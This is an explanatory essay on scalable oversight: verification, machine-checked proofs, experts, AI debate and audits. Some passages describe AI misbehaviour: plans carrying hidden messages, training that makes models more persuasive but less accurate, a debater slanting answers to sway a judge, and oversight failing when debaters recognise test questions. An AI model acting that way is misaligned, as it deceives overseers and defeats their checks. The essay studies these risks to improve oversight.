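In reply to Christiano's request, Wentworth said that he would expect not to notice flaws of this kind if they existed, and that even a genuine example would be hard to recognise. The absence of known examples is therefore very weak evidence that such flaws are rare. As indirect evidence, he argued that juries are notoriously unreliable, so there must be cases in which a lawyer exposes a bad argument and the jurors can't tell. This example is weak, since juries could instead be unreliable because they are inattentive or never hear some of the evidence.

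Before leaving the discussion, Christiano disputed the claim that the question was untestable. Difficulty comes in degrees, he argued, so researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. They can also ask people to construct hard cases, or use subjects where the truth eventually comes out, as it did with Shellshock.

Neither Christiano nor Wentworth had counted anything to support his position on this step. Christiano's argument is stronger where the truth comes out, because old mistakes surface and people can count them, but much of the work in AI alignment has no independent test, and there Wentworth's argument is stronger.

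Their remaining disagreement is partly about how much has to be checkable. Christiano's examples support delegating much useful work. Wentworth later explained that he wasn't claiming most properties are hard to check. He thinks alignment can't be outsourced if people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that nobody can check. Both could be right, since an overseer might safely delegate thousands of tasks and still be unable to confirm the one property she most needs.

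### Changing what the agent must submit

How hard it is to check an agent's work depends on what the agent hands over as well as on the task. A semiprime is the product of two primes. An agent can easily make a large one by multiplying two 300-digit primes. Recognising one from the number alone generally requires factoring it, and no known method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. If the agent must also supply the two factors, the overseer only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime.

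Checking an answer can take less work than finding it, even with small numbers. To find out whether 8,633 is a semiprime, an overseer could divide it by each prime in turn, and she would find a factor, 89, on the 24th attempt. If the agent tells her that the number is 89 × 97, she only needs to multiply the two factors and confirm that both are prime by checking that neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

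The halting problem looks hopeless partly because the agent submits only a program. If the overseer also requires a proof that the program halts, a computer can check the proof, and the overseer can reject any program submitted without one. Complexity theorists call this kind of supporting information a certificate.

She can also restrict the form of the work. Many websites let visitors write in a simple notation for bold text and links but not in HTML, the language of web pages. A particular piece of HTML may be harmless, but that is difficult to check, so the designers don't allow any. As a result, visitors can't do everything HTML allows. Restrictions and certificates put most of the extra work on the agent, which suits an overseer whose agent works faster and more cheaply than she does.

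### Four kinds of claim

Some claims have a short certificate, which is evidence that an overseer can check quickly. An overseer can check a Sudoku solution against the rules, or a semiprime's factors by multiplying them. Freivalds' test can check a matrix product with no evidence beyond the product itself. The overseer needs little of the agent's expertise to check these claims, and the size of the capability gap hardly matters.

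Claims that something is absent are harder to check, such as the claim that a program has no exploitable flaw or that a plan contains no coded message to an accomplice. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and checking one often takes very little work, but the plan itself is not proof that it contains no message. To confirm the claim, the overseer has to search every place the fault could be, or obtain a proof that covers all of them.

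Checking claims about distant consequences takes time rather than skill. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, discussed below, Jason Wei imagines someone proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli. Making the proposal takes seconds, but finding out whether the diet benefits a population takes years. Similarly, manufacturers sold hydrogenated vegetable oil for decades before researchers established how much harm it did. Replication doesn't shorten the wait, because a second expert who redoes the reasoning can only produce another forecast.

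Some claims are hard to check because the standard is unclear. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. He can't write down those values precisely enough for anyone to test a refrigerator against them. If an AI system gave him a proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right. An overseer with all of the agent's expertise in refrigerators would have the same problem.

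A single piece of work can involve all four. Suppose an AI system writes a program to schedule a hospital's operations. Staff can easily check that today's schedule doesn't double-book a surgeon. Saying that the program will never double-book one is a claim of absence, and saying that it will reduce deaths is a claim about consequences. Whether it gives the right patients priority depends on a standard that the hospital's doctors may dispute.

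### Wei's criteria

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, approaches the question from the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts towards whatever scored well. Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which depends on five properties:

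- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the ones that score best, has worked on it. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

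The list is a good guide to what AI will learn quickly, but an overseer should use it with care. She is unlikely to think a claim is easy to check if its standard is unclear or it concerns distant consequences, because the first has no objective answer and the second can't be checked quickly. Claims that something is absent are easier to misjudge. Automated tests can be quick, objective and easy to run on thousands of programs, and still be a noisy guide to whether a program is safe. Wei gives the example that any lay person can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works properly. But a lay person who sees the photographs load still can't tell whether the site is leaking her password.

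Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. This still requires expertise, but someone supplies it once, in advance. The key or tests can also contain mistakes. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a test of 50 unpublished physics problems that the physicist Suvrat Raju assembled from colleagues. Each would take a leading specialist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them and found hidden errors in several of the human answers. According to the same article, researchers have also used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal about quantum gravity, which has no answer key and which neither an experiment nor a machine can check.

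### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can now check a proof without an answer key and without understanding it. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each proof follows from the rules of logic. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody has to read the proof.

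Machine-checked proofs let people publish results well beyond their own ability. *Faster-than-power-law decay of order parameter correlations in the two-dimensional RP² model* (2026) presents a theorem in statistical physics whose human author supplied no mathematical insight. The author was unwilling to release unchecked AI output, but published the proof because the AI system had also written it in Lean. According to the paper, its prose explanation might not match the Lean version completely, so a reader who relies on the prose loses part of the guarantee.

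Checking by eye still takes a lot of effort. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford conceived First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research questions. He said that one main finding of its second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

The computer's check requires resources and has gaps, though both are modest. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel also had a bug in 2026 that could have let false proofs through. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the result. But Lean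 has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports using it to confirm that its main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms.

### Checking the statement

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

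That mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and anyone trying to prove it would get stuck. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the Lean version covered only the case *n* = 4, which Fermat himself proved, the kernel would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might think the kernel had checked the whole theorem.

Lean code sometimes proves a weaker statement than the one in the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case the paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of the conjecture's corollaries.

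How much expertise it takes to check a theorem's statement depends on the statement, not the proof. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check a correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the proof fills 13 million lines. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to check. In the Lean proof that the company Axiom produced in 2026, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard's blog reports no human who claims to have checked them all carefully. The post's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This would catch a list with a group missing, since that statement would be false, but not a definition so loose that it let in groups that don't belong.

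OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, was a harder test of this kind of checking. In October 2026 the company announced a proof, written by AI and checked in Lean, that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that a prose version ran to 1,147 pages. Five outside experts reviewed it, including the chair, David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on this kind of theory, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the prize problem to which the result belongs.

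Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) spent little of their effort checking the logic. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they told their colleagues that on 3 November they were checking that the definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The main Lean library for physics does not yet define a quantum field theory (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026), so they had no ready-made standard for comparison.

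When Douglas and colleagues announced their findings on 25 November, they wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which proof checkers do not check for.

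This is good evidence for both sides of the argument about expertise. Five people checked a result they hadn't produced, without having to judge every step of a very long proof. But they could recognise the weakness in the theorem because they knew the field about as well as anyone does, so a legislature or a company could not have replaced them with five competent programmers.

Other groups have divided the work the same way. AI agents wrote all the Lean code for *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which formalizes a result about interactive proofs. People then traced the main theorem through every definition it used, to rule out weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions. One of those people had co-written the original paper.

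Checking also has to continue after the first review. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large Lean libraries and warns that definitions can change meaning as people update the code they depend on. Expert review takes a lot of work, so people are tempted to keep building on definitions that nobody has examined. Guu calls the result semantic debt. A library with semantic debt still passes every check, but its users no longer know which mathematical claims they can rely on.

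### Security properties of software

A formal proof can serve as a checkable certificate that something is absent. Suppose a program accepts any input of eight bytes. There are about 18 billion billion such inputs, so testing a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. A proof can cover them all, and a computer can check the proof in far less time.

Such proofs have taken too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems that can write millions of lines of Lean may greatly reduce the work needed.

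Each proof covers only the property it states. Suppose someone builds a few test programs from a software library, each doing one thing at a time, and proves that they cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or programs other than the ones tested. It also doesn't establish that the library gives correct answers or keeps data secret, because a program can return a wrong number or reveal a secret without a memory error. The proof is still valuable, since attackers often exploit memory errors, but a buyer told only that the library was "formally verified" could easily believe that it was safe in every respect.

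*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software testing tool, distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification of what the system should do, the program meant to do it, and the world in which it runs. A proof can connect the specification to the program. The speaker, who likes formal methods and objects only to exaggerated claims for them, thinks the gaps between what people want and the specification, and between the program and the world, are a substantial difficulty for all formal methods. A researcher who proves that an AI system is safe according to a model of the world must still persuade people that the model is accurate.

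One proposal would require machines that make DNA to prove that each strand is safe for humans before making it. One speaker considers this far beyond present science, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material already in the human body does. Companies that make DNA already use computers to compare orders with a list of sequences known to be dangerous, but this check would miss a new sequence that is harmful in a new way.

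## Whether a less expert judge can use experts who disagree

An overseer who cannot check a claim herself can listen to two experts who disagree about it and decide which one to believe. Members of Congress were in this position when General Guetlein and CBO's analysts disagreed about Golden Dome. Researchers deliberately put human judges in the same position in debates between AI systems. Supporters of adversarial review hope that each expert will expose the other's mistakes, but the judge may be no better at assessing an objection than the original claim.

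### What a novice can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another. His novice has no opinions on the subject that she is willing to rely on, and she cannot become an expert before she has to decide. She may have five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts side with each, other experts' appraisals of the two (including their qualifications), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

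Experts' arguments help a novice less than one might expect, because they consist largely of statements whose truth she cannot judge from her own knowledge. Goldman calls such statements esoteric, and those she can judge that way exoteric. The novice is also badly placed to assess how strongly the statements support the conclusion. In the Golden Dome dispute, a senator could subtract the cost of the space-based interceptors from CBO's total, but could not say whether CBO had priced each interceptor correctly.

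Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, she has some reason to think the first knows more. He warns that speed and fluency are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also sound well informed. A novice also cannot always tell an answer from something that resembles one, so an AI system that produces a fluent reply to every objection would look impressive whether or not it was right.

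### Counting the experts on each side

It seems natural to side with the majority, but Goldman objects that experts often copy one another. Suppose that expert *X* believes a hypothesis *H*, and then expert *Y* agrees. The weight of their combined testimony is

[*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

The first ratio compares how likely *X* is to believe *H* when *H* is true and when it is false. The second does the same for *Y*, given that *X* believes *H*.

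Say the novice starts at 50 per cent and *X* is right three times in four, so the first ratio is 3 and *X*'s opinion raises her to 75 per cent. If *Y* is equally reliable, worked independently and agrees, the second ratio is also 3, and she should be 90 per cent confident. If *Y* agrees with *X* nine times in ten whether *X* is right or wrong, the second ratio is 1, and she should stay at 75 per cent. If *Y* instead reviews *X*'s work critically, endorsing 90 per cent of the true conclusions and 45 per cent of the false ones, the second ratio is 2, and an endorsement should raise her to about 86 per cent.

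On these figures, three independent experts outweigh a guru with any number of devoted followers. Ten copies of one AI model giving the same answer are more like the guru's followers than like ten independent experts.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that a dependent opinion can still add something. One reason to agree with him is that people may choose whom to follow. If *Y* is good at picking reliable experts, her decision to follow *X* is evidence that *X* is reliable, even if she then repeats everything *X* says. But the novice needs some reason to think *Y* chooses well.

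Qualifications raise a similar difficulty. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree judge that the candidate has mastered the methods and beliefs they consider fundamental. If the whole field is mistaken, a degree is mostly evidence that the candidate shares its mistakes.

### Interests and track records

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than the quality of her reasoning. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of analyses with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish that the companies' analyses were wrong, since companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked good. Bias that affects a whole discipline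 is harder to detect, because there may be no unbiased expert to compare with.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because novices can later check some claims that only experts can judge now. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe, but anyone standing there at the predicted time can see whether the astronomer was right. Someone who is right about many such questions probably has expertise, particularly if the questions had too many possible answers for lucky guesses. The novice can also place some trust in people whom these proven experts have trained or recommended.

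Goldman admits that novices often can't get this evidence. A juror can't research the witnesses' past predictions, and some disputes will take decades to settle. An overseer who employs the same experts repeatedly is better off than a juror, since she can keep a record of who turned out to be right.

### Chains of people who partly understand each other

In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija 2015) describes four mechanisms that Christiano thought would keep the experts honest and competent without each citizen having to assess them alone: citizens can rely on experts who share their aims, people with partly overlapping knowledge monitor one another,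 experts from rival parties compete, and experts who prove incompetent or unfaithful lose their reputations or positions.

The most distinctive part of the proposal is its use of people whose knowledge overlaps. A legislator may not be able to follow an economist's model, but her party's policy adviser can follow some of it, and an official with an economics degree can follow more. Each person in the chain understands enough of the next one's work to notice some kinds of nonsense. This divides the gap in knowledge between citizen and expert into smaller ones, so nobody has to understand everything.

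Prijić-Samaržija objected that citizens in this system could end up trusting experts blindly. Thomas Christiano had asked only whether the mechanisms were reliable, and they could be reliable without citizens having any idea that they were. Christiano (2015) replied in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, conceding that citizens need a reasonable basis for confidence. He had first thought that this would require them to know too much, but he credited Prijić-Samaržija with pointing out that the same mechanisms can provide that basis. They can make "alarm bells" go off when the science behind a party's policy falls well below the standards of its field, and citizens can hear these without knowing the science.

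He claims only that this would expose serious deficiencies, and he says citizens cannot evaluate many ordinary disagreements among experts. He also accepts that people who rely on shortcuts can be manipulated by how others frame an issue.

Silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if a warning would probably have reached the citizen. If each of four people in a chain passes on a justified warning 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the citizen only 41 per cent of the time. With three separate chains, at least one warning gets through 79 per cent of the time if the chains fail independently. Rival parties and newspapers may therefore matter more than any single well-informed intermediary. Somebody at the top of each chain must also understand the original work, and people may be unable to understand the work of an AI system far more capable than they are.

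### Team B

In 1976 the US government set up an adversarial review of its own intelligence analysts, who regularly prepared a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group from outside the intelligence agencies, believed these estimates had understated Soviet progress. It persuaded George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, to let outside experts examine the same data.

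There were three outside panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes its task as determining whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates suggested. The organisers deliberately chose members who already took a more sombre view of the threat. The members had at most twelve weeks. No panel had the task of arguing that the estimates overstated the threat.

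Pipes's panel concluded that the estimates had consistently understated the Soviet effort. It blamed "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The panel believed that the Soviet leadership was seeking military superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983, and saw no sign that civilian economic needs were limiting strategic weapons.

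The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), examined the procedure without trying to judge which side was right. The technical panels did best. Their members and the government's analysts listened to each other, and the committee thought the panels contributed constructively. In the debate over Soviet objectives, there was little give and take on the broader issues, and the committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. The agencies had also sent relatively junior specialists to argue against prestigious and articulate opponents, so the speakers' confidence would have been a poor guide to Soviet plans.

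Some of the panel's criticisms of past estimates were fair. Analysts in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. New evidence in the mid-1970s had also led the agencies to roughly double their estimates of Soviet military spending, though most of that correction reflected higher costs rather than more weapons.

The panel did much worse at predicting what came next. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told Congress that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976. The panel had expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a critical account, cites the historian Anne Hessing Cahn's finding that some of the CIA estimates the panel attacked as too low were in fact too high. Interviews with former Soviet officials for a 1995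 Pentagon-funded study suggested that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much fear of nuclear war restrained the leadership. Raymond Garthoff, a former ambassador who reviewed the declassified estimates for a CIA conference in 2001, judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) presents several of the analytical habits the panel criticised, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, as continuing problems in American intelligence. These habits can be real problems even if the panel's conclusions were mistaken, since a critic may correctly identify a bad method and then reach a worse answer with a different one.

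A president without expertise could have spotted some of the panel's problems. He could have seen that its members all leaned the same way and that nobody was assigned to argue the other side. He might also have noticed that the panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. Even a reader who knows nothing about submarines can see that evidence could hardly count against a conclusion defended this way. But the president could not have known in 1976 how many bombers there would be in 1984, and by then the panel's report had been influencing the debate about defence spending for years.

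### Debate and single advisers

Researchers can test judges much faster with questions whose answers they already know. Most of the early experiments on AI debate used multiple-choice questions about long stories. The judge chose between two answers without reading the story, while the debaters could read it and quote from it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023) compared debate, in which people argued for the two answers, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time and the judge asked questions. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter.

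The researchers attributed 46 per cent of the judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52 per cent of their errors in consultancies to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Greater skill would presumably help honest debaters avoid such mistakes but make advisers better at obscuring evidence. This is a reason to expect debate's advantage to grow as AI systems improve, though the researchers were extrapolating from people.

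Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without help. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct, the judges became more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates also improved a judge's accuracy, while training them as single advisers did not.

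Debate's lead over single advisers depends partly on how often the adviser in the comparison is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of an adviser's true answers and rejects 58 per cent of the false ones. She is right 74 per cent of the time if half the answers are false, but 88 per cent of the time if only one in twenty is. If she is right 84 per cent of the time with debate, whichever answer is true, she does worse on average with debate in the second case. She would still reject far more of the false answers, which matters more if accepting a single one could be disastrous.

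### When the judge can see the evidence

The judge can't read the story and starts with almost no information, so any procedure that gives her the right quotation will help her, even if she learns nothing from the debaters' arguments. In Khan's experiments, a tool also confirmed that quotations came from the story, which gave judges some evidence that neither debater could invent.

In 2022 Parrish, Trivedi, Perez and colleagues asked people familiar with a story to write arguments for a right and a wrong answer, then showed the arguments to judges who hadn't read all of it. Neither the arguments nor an added round of counterarguments made the judges more accurate, but short excerpts that people had selected from the story did.

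*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest test, in which weaker AI models judged stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and reading. Debate beat the single adviser on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser's answer at random. When the judge couldn't see the text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. On tasks where the judge had all the information and lacked only ability, the results were mixed.

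Those are the more worrying cases for scalable oversight, because an overseer of a highly capable AI system may be able to read every line of its work and still not understand it. An experiment with a hidden story tests whether debaters can pass on facts that the judge would readily understand, so it is weak evidence about whether they can pass on facts that she wouldn't. However, the mixed results came from AI judges, and people may respond differently to the same arguments.

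Later experiments gave human judges questions on which they had knowledge or beliefs of their own. Si and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to check factual claims. They worked faster with explanations from an AI model than with a search engine, and with similar accuracy, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Showing them explanations for both sides reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than with the search engine.

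Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on claims about COVID-19, including some judges who began with sceptical views about the disease. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 per cent compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 per cent for sceptics, who most needed correcting. The overall result is encouraging because the judges already held views and the topic was a real controversy. However, experts had already reached well-supported answers on these claims.

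In 2026 Zhang and colleagues returned to having a weaker AI system question a single stronger one, because this is closer to how people use AI. As described earlier, the weaker model's approval was informative on some tasks and worthless on others. The later experiments have therefore extended debate to more realistic judges and questions, but have not shown that it works when the judge cannot follow the subject.

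### One step per judge

Another approach, factored evaluation, gives each judge only a small part of an argument. If people can reliably check each part, nobody has to understand the whole argument. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2020 by showing each judge a single step. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

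Small errors are one possible reason. If an argument has eight sound steps and each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, all eight steps pass only 17 per cent of the time. Giving each step to three judges and taking the majority raises this to 42 per cent. Eleven judges per step would take 88 judgements and raise it to 91 per cent, but only if the judges make mistakes independently.

Adding judges who each check one step cannot help when the fault is in how the steps fit together. Suppose someone argues that a programme is within its budget, and that a programme within its budget needs no further review. One judge confirms that spending is below the current budget, which officials have just doubled. Another accepts the general rule, taking it to mean the original budget. Both judgements are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow because they refer to different budgets, and neither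 judge has seen enough of the argument to notice.

### Persuasion without truth

Khan's results suggest that more persuasive debaters can help a judge find the truth, but a persuasive system with no opponent can mislead the judge. In 2024 Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, a standard method, and then had people with limited time evaluate their answers. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on reading questions and 18.3 per cent on programming tasks.

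*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, which a listener could easily mistake for expertise.

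In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experiments measured whether people changed their minds or gave money, so they do not show that AI can convince a careful judge of whatever it argues. But they make it unsafe to assume that an overseer will resist an AI's bad arguments because she is used to hearing good human ones.

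An accurate argument can lead a judge to a correct verdict and still mislead her in a later decision. Suppose two systems debate whether a drug reduces deaths, and the honest side wins by saying that the drug halves them. If deaths fell from two in 10,000 patients to one, the statement and the verdict are both correct, but the judge may go on to pay far too much for the drug because she never learned how few deaths it prevents.

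Holland and colleagues describe this as a system pursuing two objectives at once, winning the debate and affecting the judge in some other way. The system can safely pursue the second as long as doing so doesn't much reduce its chance of winning. In their mathematical model, the debater pursues the second objective by slanting its answers slightly, and the amount of unrelated information it discloses per round grows with the square of the slant. If the judge tolerates only half the slant, the debater discloses a quarter as much per round and needs four times as many rounds to disclose the same total.

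They propose checking several rounds together for a persistent slant, which narrows the debater's options but gives the verifier more work. Their model has no human judges, and it measures how much information gets through rather than how people interpret it. It therefore shows that this kind of influence is possible even when verdicts are correct, but not how much AI systems could achieve with it.

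### When a judge's verdict follows the truth

A simple calculation helps to explain why skilled debaters improve some judges' verdicts and not others'. Suppose half of all claims are true. When a claim is false, the honest critic finds and explains the flaw with probability *h*, and the judge recognises it with probability *s*. When a claim is true, a dishonest critic persuades her of a flaw that isn't there with probability *b*. Her overall accuracy is

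(*hs* + 1 − *b*) / 2.

If *h* and *s* are both 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, she is right about 76 per cent of the time. Making both critics more skilful improves her accuracy only if it helps the honest critic more than the other. If *h* rises to 0.98 and *b* stays the same, her accuracy rises to 79 per cent, but if *b* also rises to 0.4, it falls to 74 per cent.

Verified quotations probably help the honest debater, because a dishonest one can choose a misleading quotation but cannot make one up. In the theory of debate, narrowing a dispute until the judge can settle it herself is meant to have the same effect. An obfuscated argument helps the dishonest debater, because the honest critic knows that something is wrong but cannot find it, so *h* is low however capable the judge is.

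The critics must also have similar access to the evidence and similar freedom to use it. Team B's critics could argue in only one direction, and CBO's analysts had to dispute a Golden Dome estimate without seeing the design. If two AI systems share training data and blind spots, the critic may miss the same flaws as the system it criticises, and their agreement will be little better evidence than one system's opinion.

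An overseer can estimate *h*, *s* and *b* by mixing in questions whose answers she knows and recording how often her judges get them right. This gives the whole procedure a track record of the kind Goldman recommends for individual experts. The record is a good guide only if the debaters cannot tell which questions are tests, and if the real questions are no harder for the judge to follow than the test questions. Keeping secret which questions are tests helps with the first condition. The second is hard to confirm when nobody can answer the real questions, and good results on easier ones may then make her overconfident.

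## What audits and spot checks detect and deter

Overseers seldom have a rival expert to call on. Most examine a sample of the agent's work and rely on the risk of discovery to deter dishonesty in the rest. Whether this works depends on the chance of an audit, the auditor's skill and the penalty. In Indonesia and Brazil, audits were assigned at random, so researchers could measure how agents responded.

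### Village roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for the work, more than its usual annual budget. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4 per cent of these projects. Officials in some randomly chosen villages learned before building began that an audit was certain. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

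Olken measured how much money went missing without relying on the auditors. After the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places in every road. They measured the depth of each material and multiplied by the road's length and width to estimate how much the builders had used. Other members of the team asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent.

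Some material disappears even from an honest project, for instance when sand blows off a truck. To see how much normally went unaccounted for, Olken's team built four short test roads from measured materials and later dug these up as well.

The holes exposed very little of each road. Ten holes cover about 0.05 per cent of the surface of a road that is a kilometre long and three metres wide. That is enough to estimate the gravel's average thickness, because a builder who skimps usually leaves the layer thin along much of the road.

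About 28 per cent of reported spending was missing in villages that had not been promised an audit, and about 19 per cent in villages that had. Olken estimates the effect at roughly eight percentage points, with estimates ranging from 4.8 to 9.1 depending on the method and on whether they include extras such as culverts. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that the auditors had already visited once did no better than villages still waiting for a visit.

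In the experiment, nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when villages were certain to be audited. The auditors rarely found proof of theft. They reported a problem in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most of these problems were faults of procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or a contract awarded without proper tendering. Villages with better paperwork scores had less money missing, but the auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road had no clear relation to the missing money, perhaps because someone walking along a road can't see how deep the gravel is.

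Most officials also faced little risk of punishment, since prosecutions were rare. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose, and in their villages the audits reduced missing spending to an estimated 6 per cent.

Officials may also have shifted to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, a large difference given that only 30 per cent of households had any. Olken found some evidence against the alternative explanation that officials worried about an audit hired relatives because they work harder. For example, officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs.

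### Asking the villagers to watch

In the same villages, Olken also tested fire-alarm oversight, which relies on residents to report problems. His team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in some villages added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, and people returned around 140 completed forms per meeting. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

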